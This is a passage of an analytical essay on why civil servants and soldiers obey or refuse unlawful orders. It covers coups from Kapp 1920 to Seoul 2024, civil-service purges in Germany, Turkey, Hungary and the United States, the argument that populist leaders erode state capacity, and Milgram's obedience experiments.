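| Army | Mostly refused to defend the government | Enforced the decree |
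| Unemployment | Low | More than five million |
| Outcome | Collapsed within five days | Papen kept control |

Officials' conduct in 1920 and 1932 fits the different legal forms of the two crises. Brecht writes that officials in 1920 did not face the dilemma of 1932, when the constitutional president himself had appointed the new chancellor. He adds that most ministerial officials supported the president both times. If he is right, their support for the president obstructed Kapp, who was attacking the president, and helped Papen, who had the president's signature.

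But the Prussian case is a poor test of this, because few officials had to choose between rival orders. The Social Democratic leadership had decided on 16 July not to resist, for fear of civil war. Severing never told the police to fight, so a policeman who stayed at his desk was obeying both him and Papen. Otto Klepper, the Prussian finance minister, later wrote that Papen had seemed unsure of himself, and that the order to the army went out only after it was clear that the ministers would not resist.

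Unemployment helps explain that decision. APuZ (1961) describes it as low in the early 1920s, whereas strikers in 1932 would have risked losing jobs that millions of others wanted. The government's parties were also weaker. The Nazis and Communists together held 219 of the 423 seats in the Prussian parliament, and neither party would defend the coalition. These conditions better explain why the ministers thought resistance was hopeless than why senior officials kept working under Papen.

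The army's attitude is harder to separate from the law. In 1920 most commanders would not fight for the government, but many would not commit to Kapp either. In 1932 the army acted for Papen partly because the president, its lawful commander-in-chief, had ordered it to.

The Prussian government had spent years putting republicans into senior posts, so officials' political sympathies should have made resistance more likely in 1932. The takeover's legal form therefore probably influenced the ministries and the army. A more direct explanation for the police is that the ministers never ordered them to resist, and nobody knows whether they would have obeyed such an order.

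### Algiers, April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, paratroopers seized Algiers for a group of retired French generals who wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. The generals' leader, Maurice Challe, had commanded the army there until the previous year. He appealed to serving commanders. Some joined him, and others refused or stalled. When a commander joined, his men received the rebels' orders from their usual officers.

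Most French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts, and many owned transistor radios. On 23 April de Gaulle broadcast an order forbidding any soldier to obey the rebels. Many conscripts then refused to leave their barracks or carried out orders as slowly as they could, and some detained their officers. The putsch collapsed on the night of 25 April.

The radio let the lower ranks hear the president directly instead of through their officers. It also let each conscript know that the others had heard him, which should be decisive according to coordination theory.

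The conscripts also had reason to prefer de Gaulle, because they wanted to go home and the generals wanted to prolong the war. French voters had backed self-determination for Algeria by about three to one in January. The professional paratroopers who had seized the city could hear the same broadcast. The regiment at the centre of the putsch still stayed with the generals almost to the end, so knowing who the lawful commander was did not by itself make soldiers obey him.

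### Moscow, August 1991

The eight Soviet officials who announced a state of emergency on 19 August 1991 included the vice-president, the prime minister, the ministers of defence and the interior, and the head of the KGB, the security service. Almost every soldier and policeman they needed already took orders from one of them. Their legal pretext was that President Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they were holding at his holiday home in Crimea, was too ill to govern, so the constitution allowed the vice-president to stand in for him.

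Boris Yeltsin, elected president of the Russian republic in June, declared the committee unlawful and told officials in Russia to obey him instead. Officials now had orders from two offices that had both existed before the crisis. Many regional leaders obeyed the committee or waited. Officers in the KGB's Alpha unit objected to storming the Russian parliament, where Yeltsin was, and the generals who were to support the assault hesitated. The defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August.

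Historians disagree about what decided the outcome. *Civil Resistance to Military Coups*, an annotated bibliography from civilresistance.info, describes *Lenin's Tomb*, by the journalist David Remnick, as emphasising both popular support for the resistance and the plotters' mistakes, and lists it alongside a contrasting interpretation. The officers' motives are also uncertain. Most of them described their refusals after the coup had failed, when a refusal was the best defence against prosecution. An officer who had only waited for a clearer order had good reason to recall defending the constitution. Brecht's memoir has the same weakness, but he left Berlin to join the lawful government before anyone knew who would win.

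### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted a self-coup, so his subordinates could not object that he had no right to his office. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law in a war or similar emergency, but he must first consult his cabinet. On the evening of 3 December, Yoon called eleven cabinet members to his office and notified the other nine too late or not at all. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that several of the eleven later testified that he had simply informed them of his decision.

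The main events took about six hours:

- **About 10:30 p.m.** Yoon declared martial law on television. Police soon closed the gates of the National Assembly.
- **About 11 p.m.** The army chief of staff, as martial law commander, issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police let lawmakers in for around half an hour, then closed the gates again.
- **Shortly before midnight.** Special forces began landing at the Assembly in helicopters. Some of them later broke windows and entered the main building.
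- **About 1 a.m.** The 190 lawmakers who had got inside, some by climbing the fence, voted unanimously to end martial law.
- **About 4:30 a.m.** Yoon's cabinet lifted it.

The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, found that he had told the special forces commander to break down the doors and bring out the people inside. The soldiers did not do so. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he had received a similar order from his commander and had told a unit on its way to the Assembly to wait before crossing the river. The court thought lawmakers were able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

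Commanders passed on the president's orders, and troops flew to the Assembly and broke in, but they moved slowly and stopped short of the last step. Higashijima, in *Three Potential Factors Fueling Democratic Breakdown in the Global South*, cites the case as evidence that democracy can survive if the military refuses the president's orders, though here the military refused only in part. Soldiers can delay much more easily than they can openly refuse, because they can still claim to have obeyed. The delay worked because the lawmakers needed only two and a half hours. It might have achieved little against a plan that allowed several days.

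South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. After the Assembly voted to do so in December 2024, soldiers and officials had a clear decision from a body with the authority to make it. The Prussian police had no such decision to rely on during the takeover of 1932, because their ministers had given up and the court took three months to rule.

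In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon and several others of taking part in an insurrection. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026) sets out the court's reasons.

| Defendant and post | Sentence | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol, president | Life | Led the insurrection |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | 30 years | Planned the deployment, drafted the decree and ran the arrest teams |
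| Noh Sang-won, former intelligence commander | 18 years | Mobilised intelligence personnel although he was a civilian |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | 12 years | Used the police to block the Assembly |
| Kim Bong-sik, Seoul police chief | 10 years | Used the police to block the Assembly |
| Mok Hyun-tae, head of Assembly security | 3 years | Kept lawmakers out despite protests from Assembly staff |

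The police chiefs may have learned of the plan only that day, but the court still convicted them. They had let soldiers into the compound while keeping lawmakers out, and the court concluded from this that they understood the purpose of the order. It acquitted a police investigator accused of helping to arrest politicians, because handing over a list could have been normal procedure under martial law. Officials who perform a routine task therefore have a defence, but they lose it as the order's purpose becomes obvious.

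The court found that Yoon had provided a list of people to arrest, including the leaders of both main parties, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Small smiles, big sentence* (2026). But the court also found that he had not planned carefully and had tried to limit the use of force. The night therefore provides little evidence about what the same soldiers would have done if ordered to shoot.

By late November 2026, most of the officers and officials convicted of playing important roles were appealing heavy sentences, according to the Korean journalist 한 (2026), in *[12·3 계엄 2년] '내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*. Yoon denies that he intended an insurrection, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027. Yoon's separate seven-year sentence, for violating the ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying and destroying the martial law proclamation,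 and using the presidential guard to resist arrest, became final in July 2026.

Formal requirements depend on officials to enforce them. In 1920 Brecht carried off the stamps that would have made Kapp's decrees look official. In Seoul, officials helped produce a falsified proclamation after the event, which made it look as though the president had followed the procedure.

Courts have disagreed about how much to blame the prime minister, Han Duck-soo. A trial court sentenced him to 23 years, partly for using a cabinet meeting to make the decree look legitimate, and an appeal court reduced the sentence to 15. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by nine votes to three and returned the case to the appeal court. WFTV's *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the judges found too little proof that Han had meant to help Yoon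 seize power, and noted Han's testimony that he had tried to dissuade Yoon. They did not challenge the findings that Han had discussed cutting off water and electricity to critical media, falsified the proclamation and lied under oath.

These rulings affect what officials can expect next time. If obeying an unlawful president can mean ten years in prison, officials have a stronger reason to stall. A strict test of intent protects those who obeyed in confusion, but also makes helping without asking questions safer. The threat of prosecution can deter only officials who think the attempt may fail.

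Yoon's guards were more obedient than the soldiers, at least at first. On 3 January 2025, after he had been suspended from office, they blocked investigators who had a court warrant for his arrest. When the investigators returned twelve days later with far more police, most of the guards stood aside. The guards' job was to protect Yoon, so their duty to him conflicted with their duty to the courts.

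### Merit systems in three interwar democracies

Many of Germany's career officials undermined its democracy in the decade after Brecht's refusal, though his refusal suggests that they also protected it. *The Limits of Meritocracy in Stabilizing Democracy* (Andersen 2021) compares Germany with Finland and Czechoslovakia. All three recruited officials on merit, had recently emerged from autocratic empires, and suffered badly in the Depression. German democracy broke down in 1933. Finland's survived, and Czechoslovakia's lasted until Germany began to dismember the country in 1938.

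Andersen explains the difference by separating impartiality from effectiveness. He follows Cornell and Lapuente in arguing that impartial officials, who treat the opposition fairly, give it less reason to support a coup. He adds that effective officials carry out the elected government's policies quickly and diligently. Voters then see that elections change something, which makes them less receptive to a demagogue who promises to sweep the system away.

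In Finland, which had fought a civil war in 1918, senior officials mediated between left and right and then implemented the reforms the parties agreed on. The president had authoritarian sympathies, but Andersen argues that the president had less reason to stage a coup against the far right because the existing administration could already contain it. In Czechoslovakia, officials mostly applied the law fairly to ethnic minorities, but the evidence is weaker. President Tomáš Masaryk had personally chosen many of the important officials, and many Slovaks and Sudeten Germans turned against the state anyway.

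German officials managed public finances well and usually paid unemployment benefits diligently, but they resisted selectively. The responsible ministries did nothing when employers gradually abandoned the eight-hour day, and conservative judges failed to deal firmly with right-wing extremists. Andersen argues that this obstruction helped the Nazis by persuading many voters that parliamentary government could not deliver.

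Andersen goes too far in claiming that officials' behaviour ensured the collapse of German democracy. Income per head fell by 7.9% in Germany between 1931 and 1932, compared with 4.6% in Czechoslovakia and 1.2% in Finland. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of Germany's much deeper slump from that of obstructive officials. Andersen also blames the failed unemployment policies mainly on chancellors, not the bureaucracy.

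The comparison is more convincing as evidence that merit recruitment does not determine how officials will behave. Job security allows an official to refuse a usurper, but it also allows him to frustrate an elected government he dislikes. Making officials more responsive to the government is risky too because, as Andersen recognises, an incumbent can use effective officials who are not impartial against the opposition.

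His account of what each quality does also fits poorly with the cross-national statistics. He expects impartiality mainly to discourage coups by the opposition, but Andersen, Knutsen and Skaaning found that administrative capacity, which they measured largely by impartiality, protected democracies only against takeovers by incumbents. Their statistics cannot show which view is right, because the ratings mix the two qualities.

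### Which cases historians remember

Writers on civilian resistance return to the same few coups. *The Anti-Coup*, by Sharp and Jenkins, uses Germany in 1920, France in 1961 and the Soviet Union in 1991 as examples of defeated coups. A 1975 essay by Adam Roberts covers the German and French cases. These writers had good reason to choose successes, since they wanted to show that resistance can work, but their examples are not evidence of how often it does.

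In a hypothetical set of fifty coups, officials refuse to cooperate in ten, five of which fail, and comply in forty, ten of which fail. The failure rate is therefore 50% when officials refuse and 25% when they comply. A reader who hears only about the five failed coups in which officials refused will think that refusal always works. Myanmar is a real case in which officials refused and the coup did not fail. After the army seized power in February 2021, very large numbers of doctors, teachers, railway workers and other state employees stopped work. The junta dismissed or arrested many of them and kept control of the central government.

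The opposite error is also possible, because a refusal can end a coup before it starts. Powell and Thyne quote an earlier scholar's claim that a coup can be documented "if successful", and think even this was perhaps too optimistic. Unsuccessful plots are harder to trace, especially if they end before any troops move. If a colonel sounds out a colleague, hears that he would never break his oath, and drops the idea, both men have good reason to keep quiet about it.

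## Case histories of governments taking control of their own civil service

Before giving an order, a leader who already holds office can replace the officials who might refuse it. Unlike most coup plotters, he may have years to do this, and each replacement can look like ordinary personnel management.

Suppose a minister wants to stop pensions in one district, and a clerk holds the file until someone names the statute that allows it. The minister can dismiss him, and his colleagues may then comply. She can change the appointment rules so that she chooses his successor, or ask applicants for the job what they think of her policies. These methods make officials more likely to obey. She can also give an aide direct control of the payment system, or move pensions to a new body that reports only to her. The clerks' views then matter much less, because fewer people have to cooperate.

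### Germany from April 1933

Hitler's cabinet issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service on 7 April 1933, less than ten weeks after he became chancellor. Two weeks earlier, parliament had passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, so the purge was formally legal. The new law let ministers remove:

- officials who had joined since the revolution of November 1918 without the usual training, many of them republicans with party connections
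- "non-Aryan" officials, which under a regulation issued four days later included anyone with one Jewish grandparent
- officials whose political past gave no guarantee that they would always support the "national state"
- anyone whose retirement would simplify the administration

Officials who lost their jobs could not challenge the decision in court.

Historians usually estimate that Germany's civil service law of April 1933 removed only 1 to 2% of all civil servants. In the senior ranks of Prussia's interior administration, where Chancellor Franz von Papen had already begun replacing republicans in 1932, about an eighth lost their posts for political or racial reasons. Many of those who stayed hurried to show their support. The Nazi party grew from about 850,000 members in January 1933 to about 2.5 million in May, and civil servants were heavily represented among the new members. Some officials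 were afraid, some agreed with the new government, and others would have obeyed it anyway. A low dismissal rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a purge changed.

President Hindenburg insisted on exempting war veterans, officials who had served since 1914, and those who had lost a father or son in the war. Nearly half of Prussia's Jewish judges and prosecutors kept their posts under these exemptions until 1935. Under the republic, officials had sworn to uphold the constitution. After Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler required them to swear obedience to him by name.

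Some legal job protection survived until April 1942, when Hitler had the Reichstag confirm that he could dismiss any official regardless of the official's rights. The deportations had been going on for months by then, so many officials helped carry them out while they still had formal tenure.

### Turkey after July 2016

President Erdoğan's government had better reason than Hitler's to fear enemies inside the state. On 15 July 2016, soldiers bombed the parliament and killed about 250 people in a failed coup. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, who denied ordering it. His movement had placed many members in the police, the courts and the army, with help from the governing party until the two fell out in 2013. Merit recruitment offers little protection against a hidden network like this, since its members can pass the exams.

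The day after the coup attempt in Turkey began in July 2016, the council that supervises judges suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors. It could hardly have investigated that many people overnight, so someone had probably drawn up the list earlier. Under a state of emergency, the government then dismissed officials by decree, publishing their names in long appendices. It only had to find that a person had some "connection" with a banned group, and an account at a particular bank or membership of a particular union could count as evidence. One decree on 1 September dismissed about 50,000 people, more than half of them education staff. By the end of the emergency in July 2018, the government had dismissed around 125,000 people.

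The purge also reached people with no apparent link to the coup attempt. In September 2016 Turkey's education ministry suspended more than 11,000 teachers whom it accused of supporting Kurdish militants, but later reinstated many of them. In 2017 voters approved constitutional amendments that let the president appoint senior officials by decree from 2018.

A special commission began accepting appeals in July 2017 and took until January 2023 to decide roughly 127,000 cases. It ruled for the applicant in about 18,000, or 14%. This doesn't show that the other 86% of dismissals were justified, because the government had chosen most of the commission's members and the commission held no hearings.

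The dismissals also deprived the state of skills it needed. The air force lost so many pilots that the government ordered back some who had left for commercial airlines. A ruler who has just survived an air attack by his own officers may well accept a shortage of pilots in order to remove those he distrusts.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote in April 2010 and two thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. Within months, Hungary's parliament let ministries dismiss officials without giving a reason. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in February 2011 but left it in force until the end of May. Parliament then allowed dismissal for "loss of confidence". In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had violated the rights of an official dismissed under the original rule,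 because she could sue but had no stated reason to dispute.

Hungary relied more on reorganisation than on mass dismissal. From 2011 the government merged most of the ministries' local branches into one office for each county and one for Budapest, under politically appointed commissioners. In 2013 a single national agency took over most municipal schools and began employing more than 100,000 teachers. This gave the government more control over schools but made them harder to run. The agency ran up debts, and head teachers complained that they had to ask it for basic supplies. After protests in 2016, the government divided the agency's work among about sixty regional centres.

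Fidesz also gave its appointees long terms, nine years for the chief prosecutor and twelve for the head of the State Audit Office. Choosing a successor required a two-thirds vote in parliament. These officials could therefore outlast the government that appointed them.

*Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, a working paper by Kaufman (2025), lists 24 democracies that seriously declined in recent decades. Half of them, including Hungary and Turkey, became electoral autocracies, which hold elections on unfair terms. Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, lost the April 2026 election despite controlling the administration. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two thirds of the seats, and Magyar called on the president and other holders of long-term posts to resign.

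Tisza's two-thirds majority lets it change the rules, whereas a bare majority would have forced it to govern alongside Fidesz's appointees for years. But removing officials before their terms end would repeat one of the methods Fidesz used. If they stay, they may obstruct policies that voters have just chosen.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Until the 1880s, American presidents gave most federal jobs to party supporters. *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026), a federal court ruling, traces how Congress replaced this "spoils system". Under the Pendleton Act of 1883, public servants had no obligation to give political contributions or service to anyone. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, an agency can remove a protected employee only for a cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service", and must first give notice and a chance to respond.

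President Donald Trump first tried to exempt policy officials from civil service protections in October 2020, under the name Schedule F. He lost the election before agencies could carry out the order. President Biden rescinded it and, according to Defense One (2026), his administration wrote rules in 2024 to make it harder to revive. Trump revived it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career, and his administration replaced the Biden rules. According to Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, the order Trump signed on 3 June 2026 covered just over 8,000 employees, down from the roughly 50,000 planned. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) (2026) gave agencies seven days to reclassify them. These employees can no longer appeal a suspension, demotion or firing to the Merit Systems Protection Board, as McKenzie (2026) explains in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into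 Schedule Policy/Career Roles*.

The order covers well under 1% of the civilian workforce of more than two million, which is some evidence that Trump did not mean to make the whole civil service dismissible at once. But the list includes senior human resources officials, who influence many other careers, and people who award grants, who influence how a lot of money is spent. As in Germany, the number of people directly affected is therefore a poor guide to the effect.

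The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary organisation that Trump created on his first day back in office, sought access to the government's computer systems, including those of the Treasury bureau that makes nearly nine in ten federal payments, worth more than $5 trillion a year. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, opposed giving DOGE staff access and left at the end of January 2025. The Treasury later told a court that it had mistakenly given one DOGE employee permission to change data in a payment system, and that it had found no sign that he used it. A judge blocked DOGE's access on 8 February, but later rulings allowed access for staff who had completed training.

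Reading payment records helps an administration find waste or fraud, which was DOGE's stated purpose. Permission to change the records is more dangerous, because whoever has it might bypass the agency that owes the money and stop payments Congress has approved. A handful of people could then do what once required the cooperation of many offices. Kapp's men lacked that cooperation in 1920, when they held Berlin but could not get a cashier to pay them.

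MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave 20 Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) personnel access to at least 14 systems between 20 January and 6 March 2025, nearly always with administrator permissions. Some received those permissions before finishing their security training, while OPM's own database administrators temporarily lost access. On 20 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that the access broke privacy law. OPM's internal investigation found no evidence that anyone had copied the plaintiffs' data out of its systems. The case shows how easily an administration can bypass its safeguards on personnel data, though not that anyone tried to use the data against people.

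The administration also added an essay question to job applications, asking applicants to name one or two of the president's orders or policies that mattered to them and explain how they would help carry them out. The question appeared in more than 70,000 job advertisements. According to Anews' *US judge blocks Trump administrations loyalty question for job applicants* (2026), these included posts for crane operators and air traffic control specialists. OPM said that the question was optional and that agencies could not base hiring on political beliefs. In September 2026 Judge George O'Toole blocked the question as a probable violation of free speech. He did not stop agencies from considering answers they already had, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*.

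An essay question like this is a weak test of loyalty, since anyone can write an enthusiastic essay. But it could discourage civil service applicants who would find writing one dishonest, and they may be the people most likely to object to an improper order later.

### Who should be able to dismiss officials

Supporters of presidential control argue that it makes officials accountable to voters. Voters can remove a president but not a regulator or a department's legal adviser, and if the president cannot dismiss the people who use his powers, voters cannot tell whom to blame. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, ruling six to three that Trump could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without the cause that the law required. Chief Justice John Roberts traced the argument to the founders, some of whom thought a single, answerable executive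 was the best protection against monarchy.

There are also practical arguments for making officials easier to dismiss. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* states that two thirds of senior executives say their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss underperforming managers. Trump argues that job protection lets a "deep state" resist his agenda (Korte, 2026, *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*). Officials do sometimes obstruct elected governments. Weimar Germany's ministries did so selectively, and Andersen thinks this helped discredit democracy there.

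Defenders of tenure reply that an official who can be fired without explanation is unlikely to refuse an unlawful order. If she has tenure, her agency must give a reason for firing her and defend it to someone outside the agency. The largest federal employees' union objected that the June order removed a safeguard against political retaliation (Washington Examiner, *Unions condemn Trump order making federal workers ‘at-will’ employees*, 2026).

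Under Trump's January 2025 order, employees in the new category need not support the president personally, but they must carry out his policies faithfully, consistent with their oath to the constitution. The order's text therefore still allows an official to refuse an unlawful instruction. The two sides mostly disagree about who decides whether the instruction was unlawful. An independent board and then a court could decide under the old rules, but now the decision may rest with the superior who gave the instruction, unless the official can find another way into court.

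Protection narrower than full tenure could make it easier to dismiss officials for poor work while giving any who claim to have refused an illegal order a quick hearing before a judge. Hard cases would remain, because officials often have to act before a court has ruled.

The law is unsettled too. *Slaughter* concerned the heads of an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not explicitly address removing lower-ranking officers, though its reasoning may affect them and civil service tenure. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve.

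On 26 October 2026, Judge Furman held that the Justice Department had illegally fired Maurene Comey, a prosecutor with outstanding reviews and the daughter of a prominent opponent of Trump. In its email firing her, the department cited only the president's constitutional powers and "the laws of the United States". Furman declined to extend *Slaughter* to prosecutors, holding that nearly two centuries of precedent let Congress restrict such removals. The department plans to appeal, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ 'unlawfully' fired Maurene Comey*. A full federal appeals court had agreed in June to hear another challenge to such firings, as Wagner (2026) reports in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*.

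### When a ruler gains from a weaker administration

Mejía Acosta and Pérez Sandoval (2026) argue in *Why Populists Hollow Out Their States* that many elected leaders deliberately weaken the state, which they call state erosion. It includes dismantling or politicising bureaucracies, hollowing out regulators, centralising control of force and redirecting public money for partisan ends. The argument that a capable bureaucracy is worth capturing assumes instead that an incumbent who captures it will want to keep it capable.

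In an interview with Gultasli, *State Erosion Is Faster Than State Building and Harder to Reverse*, Mejía Acosta describes the end of CONEVAL, a Mexican agency that evaluated anti-poverty programmes. The government first weakened the agency and put conditions on its funding, then abolished it. He thinks this made it easier to run poverty programmes that nobody could check. However, Mexico's national statistics institute took over measuring poverty in 2025, so the government did not abolish all independent checking.

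A hypothetical example shows why a ruler might want this control. A president runs a cash programme for poor families. Paying by need would gain him 2 percentage points at the next election, and steering the money to supporters would gain him 5. If an independent evaluator would expose the favouritism and lose him 4 points, favouring supporters gains him only 1, so he does better to pay by need. If abolishing the evaluator would lose him less than 3 points, he does better to abolish it and favour his supporters.

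A ruler gains nothing by abolishing the office that sends the money, because he needs it. He therefore gains most from weakening bodies that measure, audit or object, and least from weakening those that pay supporters, collect revenue or police opponents. A weak administration harms him less if he depends on favours more than on good public services, or if he has a substitute such as a party organisation, the army, private contractors or software. It harms him more if he faces a dangerous foreign enemy or wants to carry out an ambitious programme. Hitler, for example, wanted to rearm and fight a war, so a weak state would have been of little use to him.

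Hollowing out the administration can entrench a leader even though it makes the state less useful to him. Courts and auditors become less able to stop him, and an opposition that wins an election may inherit agencies too damaged to carry out its promises. A later usurper would also take over a weaker administration. Standard ratings of merit and impartiality would fall whether a ruler was hollowing out the administration or turning it into an obedient tool, so they cannot distinguish the two.

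This theory rests mostly on examples, and Mejía Acosta says it needs more empirical work. Cutting an agency can be an honest attempt to save money, and he concedes that reform is hard to tell from capture. He suggests judging by results, such as whether courts still issue fair rulings, but these may take years to appear. He also hopes federal systems will resist better, because state governments can keep their own institutions working. That protection would shrink if the same movement controlled both the national and state governments.

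### How quickly capacity disappears

Mejía Acosta argues that states take decades or even centuries to build but leaders can dismantle them very quickly. Rutgers SPAA's *When Democracy Weakens, Fair Government Follows* (2026) supports part of this claim. It reports that across 85 countries between 1996 and 2022, merit recruitment and impartiality fell most as mild democratic decline became more serious, before democracy had fully collapsed. If so, anyone who waits for a clear break with democracy before defending the civil service will probably be too late.

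American courts have preserved administrative capacity best when they acted before employees found other work. During the 43-day government shutdown of 2025, about 4,200 employees received layoff notices. A judge blocked the layoffs, and agencies reinstated those who had already left, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*. Comey, a dismissed prosecutor, waited more than fifteen months for a ruling. By then she had another job, so she received back pay and a corrected record but did not return to the prosecutors' office.

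People also leave without a formal layoff. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026) reports that thousands left the federal disaster agency, although the government never carried out a plan to halve its staff. A judge ruled the plan unlawful in September 2026. By then the agency had new leaders and had rehired some of the people it had let go. It said it was ready for the hurricane season. A quick reversal can recover part of the loss if experienced people are still willing to return.

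The longest record comes from Germany's universities, whose professors were civil servants and so came under the 1933 law. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared science departments that lost staff to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still publishing less in 1980. A tax office might recover faster, because research depends unusually heavily on a few outstanding people. But a tax office also relies on experienced staff to train new recruits, and a government that has dismissed most of those staff cannot replace their experience just by filling the jobs.

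## Experiments and surveys on whether people obey authority

A government that dismisses the officials it distrusts still depends on those who stay, and personnel records don't show why they comply. Some may fear for their jobs or agree with the government, while others may obey just because a superior gave the order. Psychologists have tried to isolate this last motive in the laboratory, where the person giving orders has no power over participants' careers.

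### Milgram's experiment

In 1961 and 1962 the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether ordinary Americans would hurt a stranger if a scientist told them to. His first report, *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), covers 40 men from the New Haven area, including postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers. They thought they had volunteered for a study of memory, and they could keep their $4.50 fee whatever happened.

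Each man drew lots with Milgram's accomplice, who posed as another volunteer. The rigged draw always made the participant the "teacher" and the accomplice the "learner". The teacher watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in another room, then sat at a panel of 30 switches labeled from 15 to 450 volts. He had to shock the learner for each mistake in a word test, moving up one switch each time. The shocks were fake. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then stopped responding. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set prompts, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on".

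In Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of the 40 men followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum of 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment had expected about 1% to reach the maximum. Milgram adds in *The Perils of Obedience* that the experimenter could not punish anyone for refusing or reward anyone for obeying. Governments can do both, so the experiment may understate how readily people would obey them.

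### Which arrangements raised or lowered obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combines the results of 21 of these versions, checked against his handwritten data sheets. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% gave the maximum shock, but the rate varied widely between versions. The table lists the versions most relevant to a state. The first row is the standard version, in which the participant could hear the learner protest from the next room.

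| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, participant gives the shocks | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Participant reads the questions, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Experimenter leaves a telephone number and goes away | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
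| Experimenter goes away but leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter puts a fellow teacher in charge and goes away | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Fellow teacher suggests shocks without having been put in charge | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Participant chooses the shocks himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Most officials who help carry out a harmful order are more like the men who read the questions in Milgram's experiments than the men who pressed the switch. Nearly all of those who read the questions (92.5%) continued to the end. But dividing up the work also gives more people a chance to refuse. If an order needed six such assistants, each irreplaceable and deciding independently, the chance that all six complied would be 0.925^6, or about 63%, the same as for one man alone at the switch. A group seizing power therefore gains from dividing up the work mainly if it can replace the few who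 refuse.

People are also more likely to refuse after seeing others refuse. In the version of Milgram's experiment where two accomplices posed as fellow teachers, one quit at 150 volts and the other at 210. The experimenter told the participant to continue without them, but 36 of 40 participants eventually refused. An official who refuses openly may therefore lead colleagues to refuse too. However, the participants could see that nothing bad happened to the two who quit. A clerk who sees soldiers arrest the first colleague to refuse may become more likely to obey.

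Conflicting orders also reduced obedience. In his essay, Milgram writes that nobody gave a shock past the point where the two experimenters disagreed. Haslam and colleagues count 4 of 20 participants who went to the maximum, because they use a second part of the session, held after the first had ended at 150 volts. Both figures suggest that a lawful government can badly weaken a usurper's authority just by continuing to give orders, as the German cabinet did in 1920. But participants who didn't know whom to obey could stop without hurting anyone, whereas officials who wait for the dispute to end in a coup may be helping whichever side has troops in the capital.

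Participants obeyed less when the experimenter was out of the room. Some assured him by telephone that they were raising the voltage while they kept using the lowest switch. A regional office can mislead a minister in the capital in the same way if she can't observe it. Participants obeyed more when they were farther from the victim. Only 16 of 40 went to the maximum voltage with the victim in the same room, and 12 of 40 did when they had to hold his hand on a metal plate to shock him. Officials who work from files are similarly distant, since they rarely see the people they harm.

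The experiments are weak evidence on the question that matters most in a coup, whether people obey someone who has no right to command them. Textbooks often cite the version in which 20% followed a fellow teacher's suggestions as evidence that they do not. In another version, 55% obeyed a fellow teacher whom the experimenter had put in charge. This resembles Arnold Brecht's rule in the Kapp Putsch, that he would work for a new chancellor if the old one told him to. But the instructions also gave the teacher in charge the power to set the shocks, while the other teacher only made suggestions, and Haslam and colleagues think this explains the gap. Each version had only 20 participants, so a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty even if the two arrangements were equally effective.

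Hardly anyone gave severe shocks unless explicitly told to. A leader who only hints at what he wants, perhaps to avoid leaving evidence, may get less cooperation than one who gives a clear order.

### Replications

Milgram wrote that researchers in Princeton, Munich, Rome, South Africa and Australia found somewhat higher obedience than he had. Ethical objections later made full repetitions of his experiment very difficult. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger partly solved this problem by stopping his sessions at 150 volts, where the learner first called out in distress. According to The Psychologist, he chose that point because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past it had gone to the end.

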